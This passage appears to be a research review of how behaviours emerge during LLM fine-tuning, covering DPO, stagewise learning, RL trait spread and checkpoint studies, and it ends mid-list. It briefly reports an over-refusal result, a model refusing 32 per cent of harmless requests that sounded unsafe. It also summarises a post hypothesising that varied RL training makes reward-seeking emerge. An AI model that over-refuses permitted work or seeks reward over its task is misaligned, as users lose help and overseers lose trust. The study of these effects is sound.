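In their experiments, every kind of response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred text. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred response had risen during SFT (from −130 to −90). The probability had moved to tokens the model already rated most likely, which may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

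Ren and Sutherland also used this explanation to devise a remedy. They first ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. After six passes, its win rate with Claude as judge was down to 54 per cent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, although the change in the probability curves is clear.

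Later work has mostly tried to control the negative push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely, and argues that preference optimisation is not inherently flawed. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used a score to find the training pairs that contribute most to the drop, and reduced the harm by filtering them out. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. It also defines a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

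This effect could mislead a researcher who uses DPO to teach the closing sentence. The gap in log-probability between answers with and without the sentence might widen at every checkpoint while the sentence itself became less likely. The researcher would see that decline only by measuring the sentence's own log-probability.

### Why simple patterns tend to come first

The influence formula describes single training steps. Over a whole run, neural networks often learn simple regularities before complex ones. The clearest evidence of this in language models comes from token statistics.

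The simplest statistic is how often each token occurs, regardless of what comes before it. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of four language models all approached these frequencies early in training, then moved away from them as the models learned to use context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that in five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, the model's probabilities first came to resemble single-token frequencies, then those of pairs and longer sequences.

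*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) concludes that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. The researchers counted single tokens and token pairs in Pythia's training data, generated sequences that matched those counts but were otherwise random, and measured each Pythia checkpoint's loss on them. A model that relies on pair frequencies should do well on pair-matched text, then get worse at it as it learns the more complex patterns of real language.

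The order of learning seems fairly general. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that neural models learned grammatical phenomena in much the same order across architectures, sizes and training sets, so one model's order could be used to predict that of another with similar average accuracy. Models that only count five-token sequences followed a very different path, so the order depends partly on the kind of learner.

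Deep linear networks, which multiply by several weight matrices in succession with nothing nonlinear in between, offer a mathematical account of such an order. Take the smallest case, with two weights a and b, whose product u = ab should match a target s. With squared-error loss and both weights starting equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is near zero, growth is slow because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. As u grows the process speeds up, then slows again near the target. Starting from u₀, it reaches half the target at

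t = (1 / 2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a regularity of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. Under simplifying assumptions, a larger network can learn many such regularities independently, strongest first. After it learns one and before it learns the next, the loss is nearly flat because the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. As the network moves from one saddle point to the next, the loss falls in steps, even though the data and the learning rule stay the same. "Simple" here means strongly correlated with the output, which need not match what a person would call simple.

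*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends a related theory to reinforcement learning. The extended theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) to complex policies with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, rose.

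Fine-tuning fits the saddle-to-saddle account less well than training from scratch, because a base model's weights are far from zero. LoRA's added term BA starts at zero, but usually only B is zero and A is random. In the two-weight case, this corresponds to starting at a = 1 and b = 0, and u grows immediately, without a plateau. Whether a run begins with a long plateau therefore depends on its starting weights as well as on the rule.

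### A broad habit against a conditional rule

The rule "end every answer with the sentence" is simpler than "end cookery answers with the sentence and leave others alone", so the theory suggests that a model will often learn the broad habit first and restrict it later. The toy model can illustrate this inference but can't establish it for a real language model.

If the toy model trains only on cookery prompts, its shared weight and its cookery weight rise equally. By the time compliance on cookery prompts reaches 90 per cent, compliance on tax prompts has reached 50 per cent, and nothing in the training data lowers it.

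Now suppose that half the examples are tax answers without the sentence. The model already omits the sentence from most tax answers, so at the start each tax example pushes the shared weight down with strength only 0.1, while each cookery example pushes it up with strength 0.9, and the weight rises. With small steps, tax compliance climbs from 10 per cent to a peak of about 19 per cent, even though every tax example lacks the sentence. It reaches that peak when cookery compliance is about 62 per cent, then declines towards zero.

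Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, found a similar course in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Across checkpoints, the models learned the most abstract, global patterns first and local dependencies later. They over-generalised from the start, then gradually did so less as training continued. This is the closest experimental support here, but the models were trained from scratch, so they had no existing concept of the condition to draw on.

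A pretrained model may well have a strong cookery signal, which could reverse the order of learning. If the cookery signal in the toy model is three times as strong as the shared signal, nine tenths of the learning goes through the cookery weight. Training on cookery alone then raises tax compliance to only about 15 per cent by the time cookery compliance reaches 90 per cent. A base model that already separates cookery sharply from other subjects might therefore learn the conditional rule almost directly. If the model represents the condition weakly, as it might for whether a question has an odd number of words, it would probably over-use the rule for a long time first.

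### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so a behaviour's current frequency affects how fast it can grow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this. If π is the share of responses that show a behaviour, g is the extra reward it earns, and κη is a constant for the training recipe, the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

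dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

The factor π(1 − π) appears because training can compare responses with and without the behaviour only if both occur. It is 0.25 when half the responses show the behaviour and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so for the same reward, the more common behaviour initially gains log-odds about 25 times as fast.

In the report, the SFT checkpoint alone gave some indication of later behaviour, but how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Adding each behaviour's reward advantage improved the predictions. A related equation, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each reward component across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation is useful for estimating how far training will move a model, but its prediction for any one run may be considerably off.

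*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait spread or recede. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models and report that the measurements support it. Even an accurate breakdown of the pressures in a run is not yet enough to forecast when a trait will take over.

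Variety in the training environments may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking (habitually reasoning about how to obtain reward) more likely to emerge. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there gets all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets ten, while a strategy whose improvements carry over between environments can still benefit from all 1,000. In the influence formula, the general strategy has a large K between environments.

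In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, each response either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, and both approaches can improve with practice. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers better between environments, it comes to dominate when there are enough environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and in the model the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The post calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that every response falls into one of two classes, and proposes controlled experiments to test them. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic transfers well without being reward-seeking, so the argument favours any general strategy, including harmless ones.

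For a narrow rule, the effect of varied training prompts should depend on where graders reward the behaviour. If they reward the closing sentence on every subject, varied prompts should strengthen the habit of using it everywhere. If they reward it on cookery and penalise it elsewhere, the same prompts supply the counterexamples needed to learn the conditional rule.

### Why theory cannot date a rule's appearance

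None of these theories can predict the step at which a given rule will appear in a real run. The influence formula holds for one small step from known weights, and K must be remeasured as the weights change. Most developers also fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight using past gradients, so the plain inner product is only a rough guide even for that one step.

Starting conditions are a further difficulty. In the linear example, lowering u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the waiting time for the regularity of strength 1 from 3.5 to 6.9, without changing which regularity comes first. Reinforcement learning can be far more sensitive. For a rare behaviour, the equation above implies that the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/π, so a behaviour that starts in one response per 100,000 takes about ten times as long to spread as one that starts in one per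 10,000. A researcher who sampled 1,000 responses from each model would probably see neither. The researcher can directly compute the probability of a fixed sentence, but not of a behaviour that can be worded in countless ways.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows that fitted predictions can fail outside the settings they were fitted to. The study trained agents to switch to a different action after their own failures, against a prior habit. Below a threshold, training only reinforced the habit. Above it, the agents discovered the new action and applied it across rules. A formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the result for a left-out recipe that lay between the others, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. In four public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, single decisions behaved as expected, but the model could not yet play whole games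 reliably enough to test the threshold.

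## Behaviour tested throughout instruction tuning

Researchers can't predict from theory when a behaviour will appear, so they have to test for it at many points in a training run. Most such studies track broad instruction following and related abilities rather than a narrow rule. They suggest that models need very little tuning to answer requests well, while other behaviours keep changing long afterwards, sometimes for the worse.

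### The first curves

In 2023 researchers introduced the Instruction Following Score (IFS) to tell base models from instruction-tuned ones. It measures how often a model gives a well-formatted response to partial and full sentences. They computed it during supervised fine-tuning of 7B and 13B LLaMA models and found that the models learned to follow instructions relatively early. A second metric, ObjecQA, which tracked how objective the models' predictions were, changed fastest around when the IFS levelled off. The researchers therefore proposed using the IFS to decide when to stop training. Once a model's answers have the right format, further tuning may mostly change their content.

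The IFS measures the form of an answer, so it can't show whether the answer is right. Later studies test separate skills, which often don't improve together. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, covered more than 500 checkpoints of models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, and its dataset had over 40,000 Chinese instructions in ten categories of ability. More data and larger models helped some abilities much more than others.

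### A code model tuned in two stages

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, give the most detailed set of curves. They tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model for programming, on two public sets of programming requests with answers, first OSS-Instruct (75,000 examples) and then Evol-Instruct (110,000). They tested the model at seven points in the first stage and five in the second.

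The nine tests fall into three groups. Instruction tests put a request inside a chat template. Completion tests give the model the start of a piece of code, with a comment describing what the code should do, and the model writes the rest. Infilling tests give the model the code on both sides of a gap, and it must write only the missing piece. Most scores are the percentage of problems the model solves on the first attempt.

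| Test | Base model | 5% of first set | All of first set | 20% of second set | All of second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (instruction) | not tested | 81.7 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| MBPP (instruction) | not tested | 78.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| BigCodeBench (instruction) | not tested | 36.1 | 35.1 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| DS-1000 (instruction) | not tested | 12.7 | 14.6 | 33.2 | 37.9 |
| BigCodeBench (completion) | 39.7 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
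| ClassEval (completion) | 35.9 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 59.3 |
| HumanEval (infilling) | 71.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| SAFIM (infilling) | 48.0 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 50.5 | 45.3 |
| ClassEval (infilling) | 79.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 |

After the first 3,750 examples, or 5 per cent of the first set, the remaining 181,250 made little difference to the model's scores on three coding tests. On HumanEval, it scored 81.7 at that point and again at the end of both stages, and ranged from 76.8 to 82.3 in between. That range is a difference of nine of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the standard error of each score is about three points. Scores fell slightly on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and on the instruction version of BigCodeBench.

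The instruction tests use the chat template, so Chang, Ho and colleagues did not run them on the base model. Their results therefore can't show whether the first 3,750 examples taught the model to follow instructions. The base model's HumanEval score could have been near zero, in which case the model changed a great deal before the first measurement, or it could already have been close to 80. Other experiments, which vary the data or the starting model, suggest that much of the ability to follow instructions predates tuning.

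Chang, Ho and colleagues seem to have trained the 12 tested models separately, on progressively larger subsets of each dataset, rather than saving them during a single run. Their training times suggest this: about 20 minutes for two passes through 5 per cent of the first set and 40 minutes for 10 per cent. If so, the curve shows how much data the model needs, not the step at which it changes. Training separately lets each model complete its own learning-rate schedule, which is an advantage. But neighbouring points may differ by chance, so a dip followed by a recovery doesn't mean that a model lost an ability and then regained it.

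Scores on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, followed a very different curve. They stayed between 9.3 and 15.5 throughout the first dataset, then reached 33.2 a fifth of the way through the second. Pass/fail scoring may exaggerate how sudden the improvement was, but sampling error of one or two points can't explain a rise of nearly 19. Chang, Ho and colleagues report that the average instruction score was 11.68 per cent higher in the second stage, which they take as a sign that instruction following kept getting stronger. In points, the average rose by 6.0, but 5.8 of that came from DS-1000 alone.

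The jump coincides with the change of dataset, so it may reflect what the new data contains. Evol-Instruct may have more problems that resemble DS-1000, or it may give the model more practice at keeping to an output format, which matters here because the model is supposed to output only the code that belongs after a marker. A researcher could check by training for just as long on more OSS-Instruct-style examples instead, or by using the two datasets in the opposite order. If the jump moved to wherever Evol-Instruct began, the data would be the likely cause. Without such a control, the curve can't show that the jump would have happened even if the dataset hadn't changed.

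### What the code model lost

The average infilling score fell from 66.10 for the base model to 64.80 over the first stage and 64.61 over the second. The paper lists one of the base scores as both 79.40 and 79.94, and the higher value would make the base average 66.28. Either way, the loss is under two points, much less than the variation between models on SAFIM, which covers four programming languages. Three neighbouring models in the second stage scored 50.5, 37.4 and 48.2 on SAFIM, and three of that stage's five models beat the base model. ClassEval infilling is better evidence of a loss, because all 12 tuned models scored below the base model and the scores gradually fell from 78.4 to 77.1.

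The two completion tests moved in opposite directions. ClassEval completion rose from 35.9 to 59.3, with more than half of the gain already there after 3,750 examples. BigCodeBench completion fell from 39.7 to 27.9, and most of that drop came in the second stage. An average of the two hides both changes. (The paper's base average of 42.98 also doesn't match the two scores it lists, whose mean is 37.80.)

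Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scores 46.5 on BigCodeBench completion, which is better than the base model. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't have to cause the large loss seen in the experiment, which must depend on the tuning recipe. The infilling loss looks more general. Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B model scored below its base model on all three infilling tests, and most of the other instruction-tuned models in the study scored below theirs on most of the tests.

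Part of this loss may come from a change of habit. Chang, Ho and colleagues sorted samples of failed answers by hand. On HumanEval infilling, extra or redundant code accounted for 10 per cent of the base Qwen 7B model's failures and 48 per cent of the official instruction-tuned model's. A model that has learned to write complete answers may keep writing after it has filled a one-line gap, even if it hasn't forgotten any programming.

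### Following the supplied text, then falling back on memory

When a model has to answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, its answer shows which of the two it relied on. Goyal, Baek and colleagues ran such tests throughout instruction tuning in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024). In one, a passage implies that the capital of France is Lyon. Another asks for a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". The second test is close to a narrow rule stated in the prompt, since the model has to meet one specific requirement against a strong habit.

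Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets for up to two passes. In their main example, the share of cases in which Llama2-7B followed the passage rose from 30 per cent before tuning to 60 per cent, then fell to about 35. On questions about invented world events, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent, then declined gradually. On the quotation test, it rose from 40 to 70 per cent, then began to decline well before the end of the first pass. All three model families and all three datasets showed the same rise and fall.

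Meanwhile, the average score on four standard tests of maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving. In the main example, comparing only the base model with the finished one would have shown a gain of five points, but not the rise of 30 and subsequent fall of 25 behind it.

To find the cause of the fall, Goyal and colleagues removed different parts of the Alpaca dataset and tuned Llama2-7B on the rest. They first removed examples that named countries or their capitals, about 5 per cent of the data, and tested the model on capitals. The fall remained, so the model was not simply memorising facts that contradicted the test passages. The fall also remained when they kept only the examples that included supplied text, about 30 per cent of the data. It almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict *without*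 the supplied text. The same filter also worked on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. However, the model tuned on the filtered Alpaca data did worse on the standard tests.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation fits the influence formula, in which an example's training signal shrinks as the model learns it. At first, the examples that can't be answered without the passage have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and the model learns to use passages. Then a larger share of the signal comes from examples the model can also answer from memory, such as a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, paired with an overview of his career. Relying more on memory reduces the loss further. Goyal and colleagues derive this sequence for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In the larger Llama model, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, but they don't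 claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

Later work suggests that the decline is partly specific to certain kinds of prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in three families. The tuned models were much less likely to accept a false statement when it was terse and unsupported, but they were not similarly sceptical of the other form of contradiction in the study. They also declined to give either answer more often, and in the Gemma family the number of prompts where this happened rose from 0 to 48. It may be sensible for a model to doubt a bare claim that contradicts everything else it has learned, but not to ignore an updated record. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models lose some of their ability to use supplied text when the chat template is applied.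 A curve measured only with the template may therefore overstate what the model has lost.

### Which passages a model uses

Because few training checkpoints had been released, Wangsajaya and colleagues trained their own Llama-3.2-1B model, saving it every 1,000 steps during SFT and every 250 during DPO. They then looked at what distinguished the passages the model used from those it ignored. Their measure, AUROC, compares a question the model answered from its passage with one it didn't. For word overlap, it is the chance that the first question shares more words with its passage than the second does. A value of 0.5 means that overlap doesn't predict whether the model used the passage, and a value near 1 means that the passages it used almost always had more overlap than those it ignored.

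During SFT, the AUROC for word overlap rose, while the AUROCs for length and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) fell. The model came to favour passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues found changes in the same direction in the released models they tested at the end of each stage.

Accuracy did not improve along with this. It stayed around 80 to 90 per cent on two question-answering datasets and around 50 per cent on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset where guessing would score 33 per cent. AUROC depends on which questions the model gets wrong, so it can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, a model might answer 85 of 100 questions correctly both before and after SFT. If its 15 errors are scattered at first but later fall mostly on long, awkward passages, AUROC moves away from 0.5.

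Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that the model uses ease of reading as a shortcut instead of properly judging whether a passage is relevant. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. Giving the model the same facts in easier and harder wording would test this more directly.

Wangsajaya and colleagues took one of their datasets from Goyal and colleagues, but accuracy on it showed no large rise and fall. The two studies used different models and tuning data, and Wangsajaya and colleagues told the model that it was answering a reading-comprehension question. Their result suggests that the rise and fall is not universal, though it doesn't refute the earlier result.

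DPO then brought the sensitivities back to roughly their level before SFT, although less consistently on DRUID. In Llama-3.1-8B, it instead strengthened the preference for word overlap. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the preference data. In the data for the 8B model, preferred responses scored 0.031 higher than rejected ones on the overlap measure, compared with 0.008 in the data for the 1B model. The two models also differed in size and SFT data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

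### When a model's expressed opinions settle

Instruction tuning can also change the side a model takes on political and moral questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) asked checkpoints of Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the probabilities were then averaged.

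The study describes each change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the difference in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Noisy measurements widen this interval, which can make a stance seem to settle sooner.

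When Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and had essentially peaked after 9 per cent of the stage. With Alpaca, whose examples are synthetic tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach general helpfulness, so the change in stance was a side effect. To get answers from the base model, the researchers added the word "Response:" to its prompts, so its measurement isn't perfectly comparable and some of the early change may come from the format.

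Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on standard preference data with three methods: DPO, a variant called SimPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, and PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a separately trained reward model. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. They describe the drift as minimal, though the climate change shifts are hard to call negligible next to the 0.38 from SFT.

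The type of data seems to matter at least as much as the stage. In standard preference data, the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style or tone but not in stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated a pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the 3B model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, which they attribute to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SFT may therefore fix a model's expressed values in ordinary pipelines mainly because the preference data used later provides little signal to change them.

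A different pipeline produced larger changes after SFT. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that the safety-related values Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They predicted much of the DPO change from the preference data and the model's activations before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.741. A longer write-up, *where do llm values come from*, describes tests after each of five training stages, which found the largest changes in SFT and DPO.

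Other comparisons between stages point to SFT as the main source of change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that OLMo-2-7B's failures to recall information from its prompt fell from 194 in 400 to 58 during SFT, then only to 49 and 48 after the next two stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had learned from their SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but the habits generally persisted. Both studies tested models only at the end of each stage, so they don't show when during SFT the changes happened.

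### How early is early?

The four main studies all report early changes, but the gaps between their measurements limit what each can date.

| Study | Spacing of tests | Base model tested? | What the curves can date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, Ho and colleagues | First after 3,750 examples | Not on instruction tests | The amount of data by which most instruction scores had levelled off |
| Goyal and colleagues | Several within the first pass | Yes | The peak in following supplied text |
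| Wangsajaya and colleagues | Every 1,000 SFT steps | Yes | The stage in which sensitivities formed or faded |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Every 100 or 500 SFT steps | Yes, with an altered prompt | The fraction of SFT by which a stance had settled |

Wangsajaya and colleagues saved their first checkpoint after 1,000 steps. With the batch settings they list and four processors, their model had by then trained on 128,000 examples, about 34 times as many as the first tuned model that Chang, Ho and colleagues tested. That earlier model had itself trained on more data than the whole invented cookery study uses. If a model learns to answer requests within its first few hundred examples, none of these curves would show how.

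The evidence for early change is therefore good, but it gives only an upper limit on when broad instruction following begins. It doesn't show that the model changes abruptly, or that a narrow rule appears at the same time. It also doesn't mean that a developer should stop training early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tuned models to act as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, and tested them after every pass through the data. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after the first pass. But the share of tasks completed was highest after the third pass or later in every run, so stopping at the lowest loss would have left the model less capable.

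Abilities also decline at different times. Use of a supplied passage can peak and fall within the first pass through the training data, BigCodeBench completion dropped mainly after a change of dataset, and ClassEval infilling declined gradually. In each case other scores were steady or rising, so an average across tests could have hidden the decline. The safest approach for a researcher tracing a narrow rule is to decide before training which behaviours might suffer, then plot each one separately, starting with the base model.

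## Experiments that vary the training data or the starting checkpoint

A curve can show that after a few thousand examples a model answered requests well, but not which part of those examples taught it to. Ordinary instruction tuning combines the requests, the answers, the pairing of each request with its own answer, the chat template and a particular style. In the invented cookery study, the examples also include the closing sentence. Saving more checkpoints doesn't separate the effects of these parts, because every checkpoint has been trained on all of them in the same proportions.

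To separate the effects of the training data from those of the starting checkpoint, researchers train several models and change one thing between them. If they leave something out of the data and the behaviour still appears, the behaviour didn't depend on it. If they fine-tune different checkpoints on the same data, they can see how much of the result depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

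### Training on answers without the requests

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned on responses without their requests, a method they call response tuning. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen answers, and replaced every request with an empty string, keeping the chat template. Ordinary SFT raises p(response | instruction), whereas response tuning directly raises only the probability of the response without an instruction. The training data therefore never pairs a recipe with a request for one.

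They scored the models with AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two answers to the same request, with a correction for length. They compared each model with the same base model tuned on the complete LIMA pairs, so 50 per cent would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4 per cent of the comparisons and the response-tuned version won 43.3 per cent. For OLMo-7B the figures were 4.7 and 43.7 per cent.

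Hewitt and colleagues tested two more mundane explanations. The template's markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might have cued the model's behaviour, so they repeated the experiment on Llama-2 with the labels A and B. The win rate was still 41.8 per cent. The second explanation was that 99 of the LIMA answers begin by restating the request, which could indirectly teach the model how requests and answers are paired. After they had those answers rewritten, response-tuned OLMo had a win rate of 43.3 per cent, although the result varied more between training runs.

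An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran much the same experiment on newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Human evaluators accepted 84 per cent of the answers from a response-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 90 per cent from one with 9 billion. An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B only on passages from news articles that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly assistant's tone, and the model could then explain how to make an omelette.

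### Why the base model doesn't answer anyway

If a base model already knows which answer goes with which request, it's puzzling that it doesn't give the answer. Hewitt and colleagues propose that it can rank answers correctly while rating some other kind of text higher than any of them. They call this the response-ranking capability, and it holds when

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

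where response′ is a good answer to a different, randomly chosen instruction.

Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, a paragraph about tax 10⁻⁶⁰, and a list of further requests 10⁻²⁰. The model ranks the recipe above the tax paragraph but writes the list. If training made every answer 10³⁰ times as likely relative to other text, the recipe would become the most likely of the three without the model learning anything about recipes.

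On pairs from the Alpaca dataset, the inequality held 80.4 per cent of the time for base Llama-2-7B and 77.4 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. Tuning therefore did not improve the matching by this measure. Length may explain some of the failures, because a long text has a lower total probability than a short one, so a short irrelevant answer can be more probable than a long correct one.

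This is some of the best evidence for the elicitation account of broad instruction following, but it applies less well to specific requirements. An and colleagues used InFoBench, a test that splits each request into separate requirements, and measured the share that each model met after training on Alpaca.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on responses only | Tuned on full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
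| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In one case the request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. These formatting requirements are narrow rules, so pairing requests with answers in training probably matters more for following narrow rules than for answering in general.

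An and colleagues also tested something closer to a conditional rule. They added 500 refusals of unsafe requests to 1,000 Alpaca responses and again trained on the responses without the requests. Gemma-2-9B then refused 88 per cent of unsafe test requests, compared with 92 per cent after training on full request-response pairs and 42 per cent after response tuning without the added refusals. It also refused 32 per cent of harmless requests that sounded unsafe. The smaller Gemma model refused only 45 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 90 per cent after training on full pairs, so not every base model can learn the condition from responses alone.

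The wording of these refusals probably helped, because each one mentions the harm the model is declining to assist with. The closing sentence in the cookery study gives a similar clue by mentioning cooking times and a dish. A base model might therefore restrict that sentence to cookery more readily than it would restrict a meaningless ending, such as a row of hash marks.

### Training on a single task

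Response tuning still shows the model many kinds of good answer. To test whether this variety is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained each model on a single task and then gave it general requests. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model beat the LIMA-tuned version of the same base model.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
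| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

These scores are win rates against a fully tuned model, not the shares of requests that the models followed. The maths-tuned model's score of 23.7 means that its answer beat the fully tuned model's about one time in four. Hewitt and colleagues found that models with reasonable answers generally scored above 10. When they asked the recipe-tuned model how US states got their names, it began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, and then gave a somewhat coherent list of states.

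Chess is the exception, since Llama-2 fine-tuned on chess games scored no better than the untuned model. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because most games open with one of very few moves. Training can therefore make the first token nearly certain whatever the request, and once the model has written an opening move, it continues the game. Poems can start in many more ways, so training on them leaves the first token much less predictable. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but a researcher could test it by putting a different sentence of commentary before each training game.

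### Two narrow rules in the maths data

The maths-tuned model is the closest published counterpart to the invented cookery study. Its 1,000 training examples all had the same form of ending, and none showed where the ending should stop. The answers also follow a second fixed rule: they repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets before giving its result.

To see how far the maths style spread, Hewitt and colleagues gave the model the LIMA requests. They measured how similar each request was to the training problems, and whether the model's response was more like the maths answers or ordinary LIMA answers. The bracket notation appeared mostly in responses to requests very like the training problems, but the hash marks appeared in most other responses too.

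The influence formula suggests a reason. The bracket notation appears only next to arithmetic, so training on it should mainly affect text that contains arithmetic. The hash marks appear at the end of answers, and the network may represent the end of a maths answer much like the end of a history answer. K would then be large between the two, so training on one would change the network's output on the other. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test this inference.

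They also didn't report the exact share of answers that ended in hash marks. They didn't test the model during training, so the leak may have been there from the first steps, or it may have been wider early on and then shrunk. And they didn't add examples without the ending, so the experiment can't show whether the model could have learned to restrict it.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers who tune a model for one task to test it as thoroughly as they would a general chatbot. This advice matters much more when the narrow examples are harmful than when the result is only a nuisance, such as stray hash marks.

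### Three hand-written rules

Since such different training data all led to instruction following, Hewitt and colleagues guessed that only a simple change to the base model's probabilities is needed. They tested this without any training. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for every token w, given the text so far x, by a probability from a small program:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

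Z(x) is the sum of these products over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The program gives each token a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, so a score of s multiplies a token's probability by eˢ before rescaling. It has three rules:

- Raise the score of the end-of-sequence token steadily as the response gets longer, by 15 for every 250 tokens.
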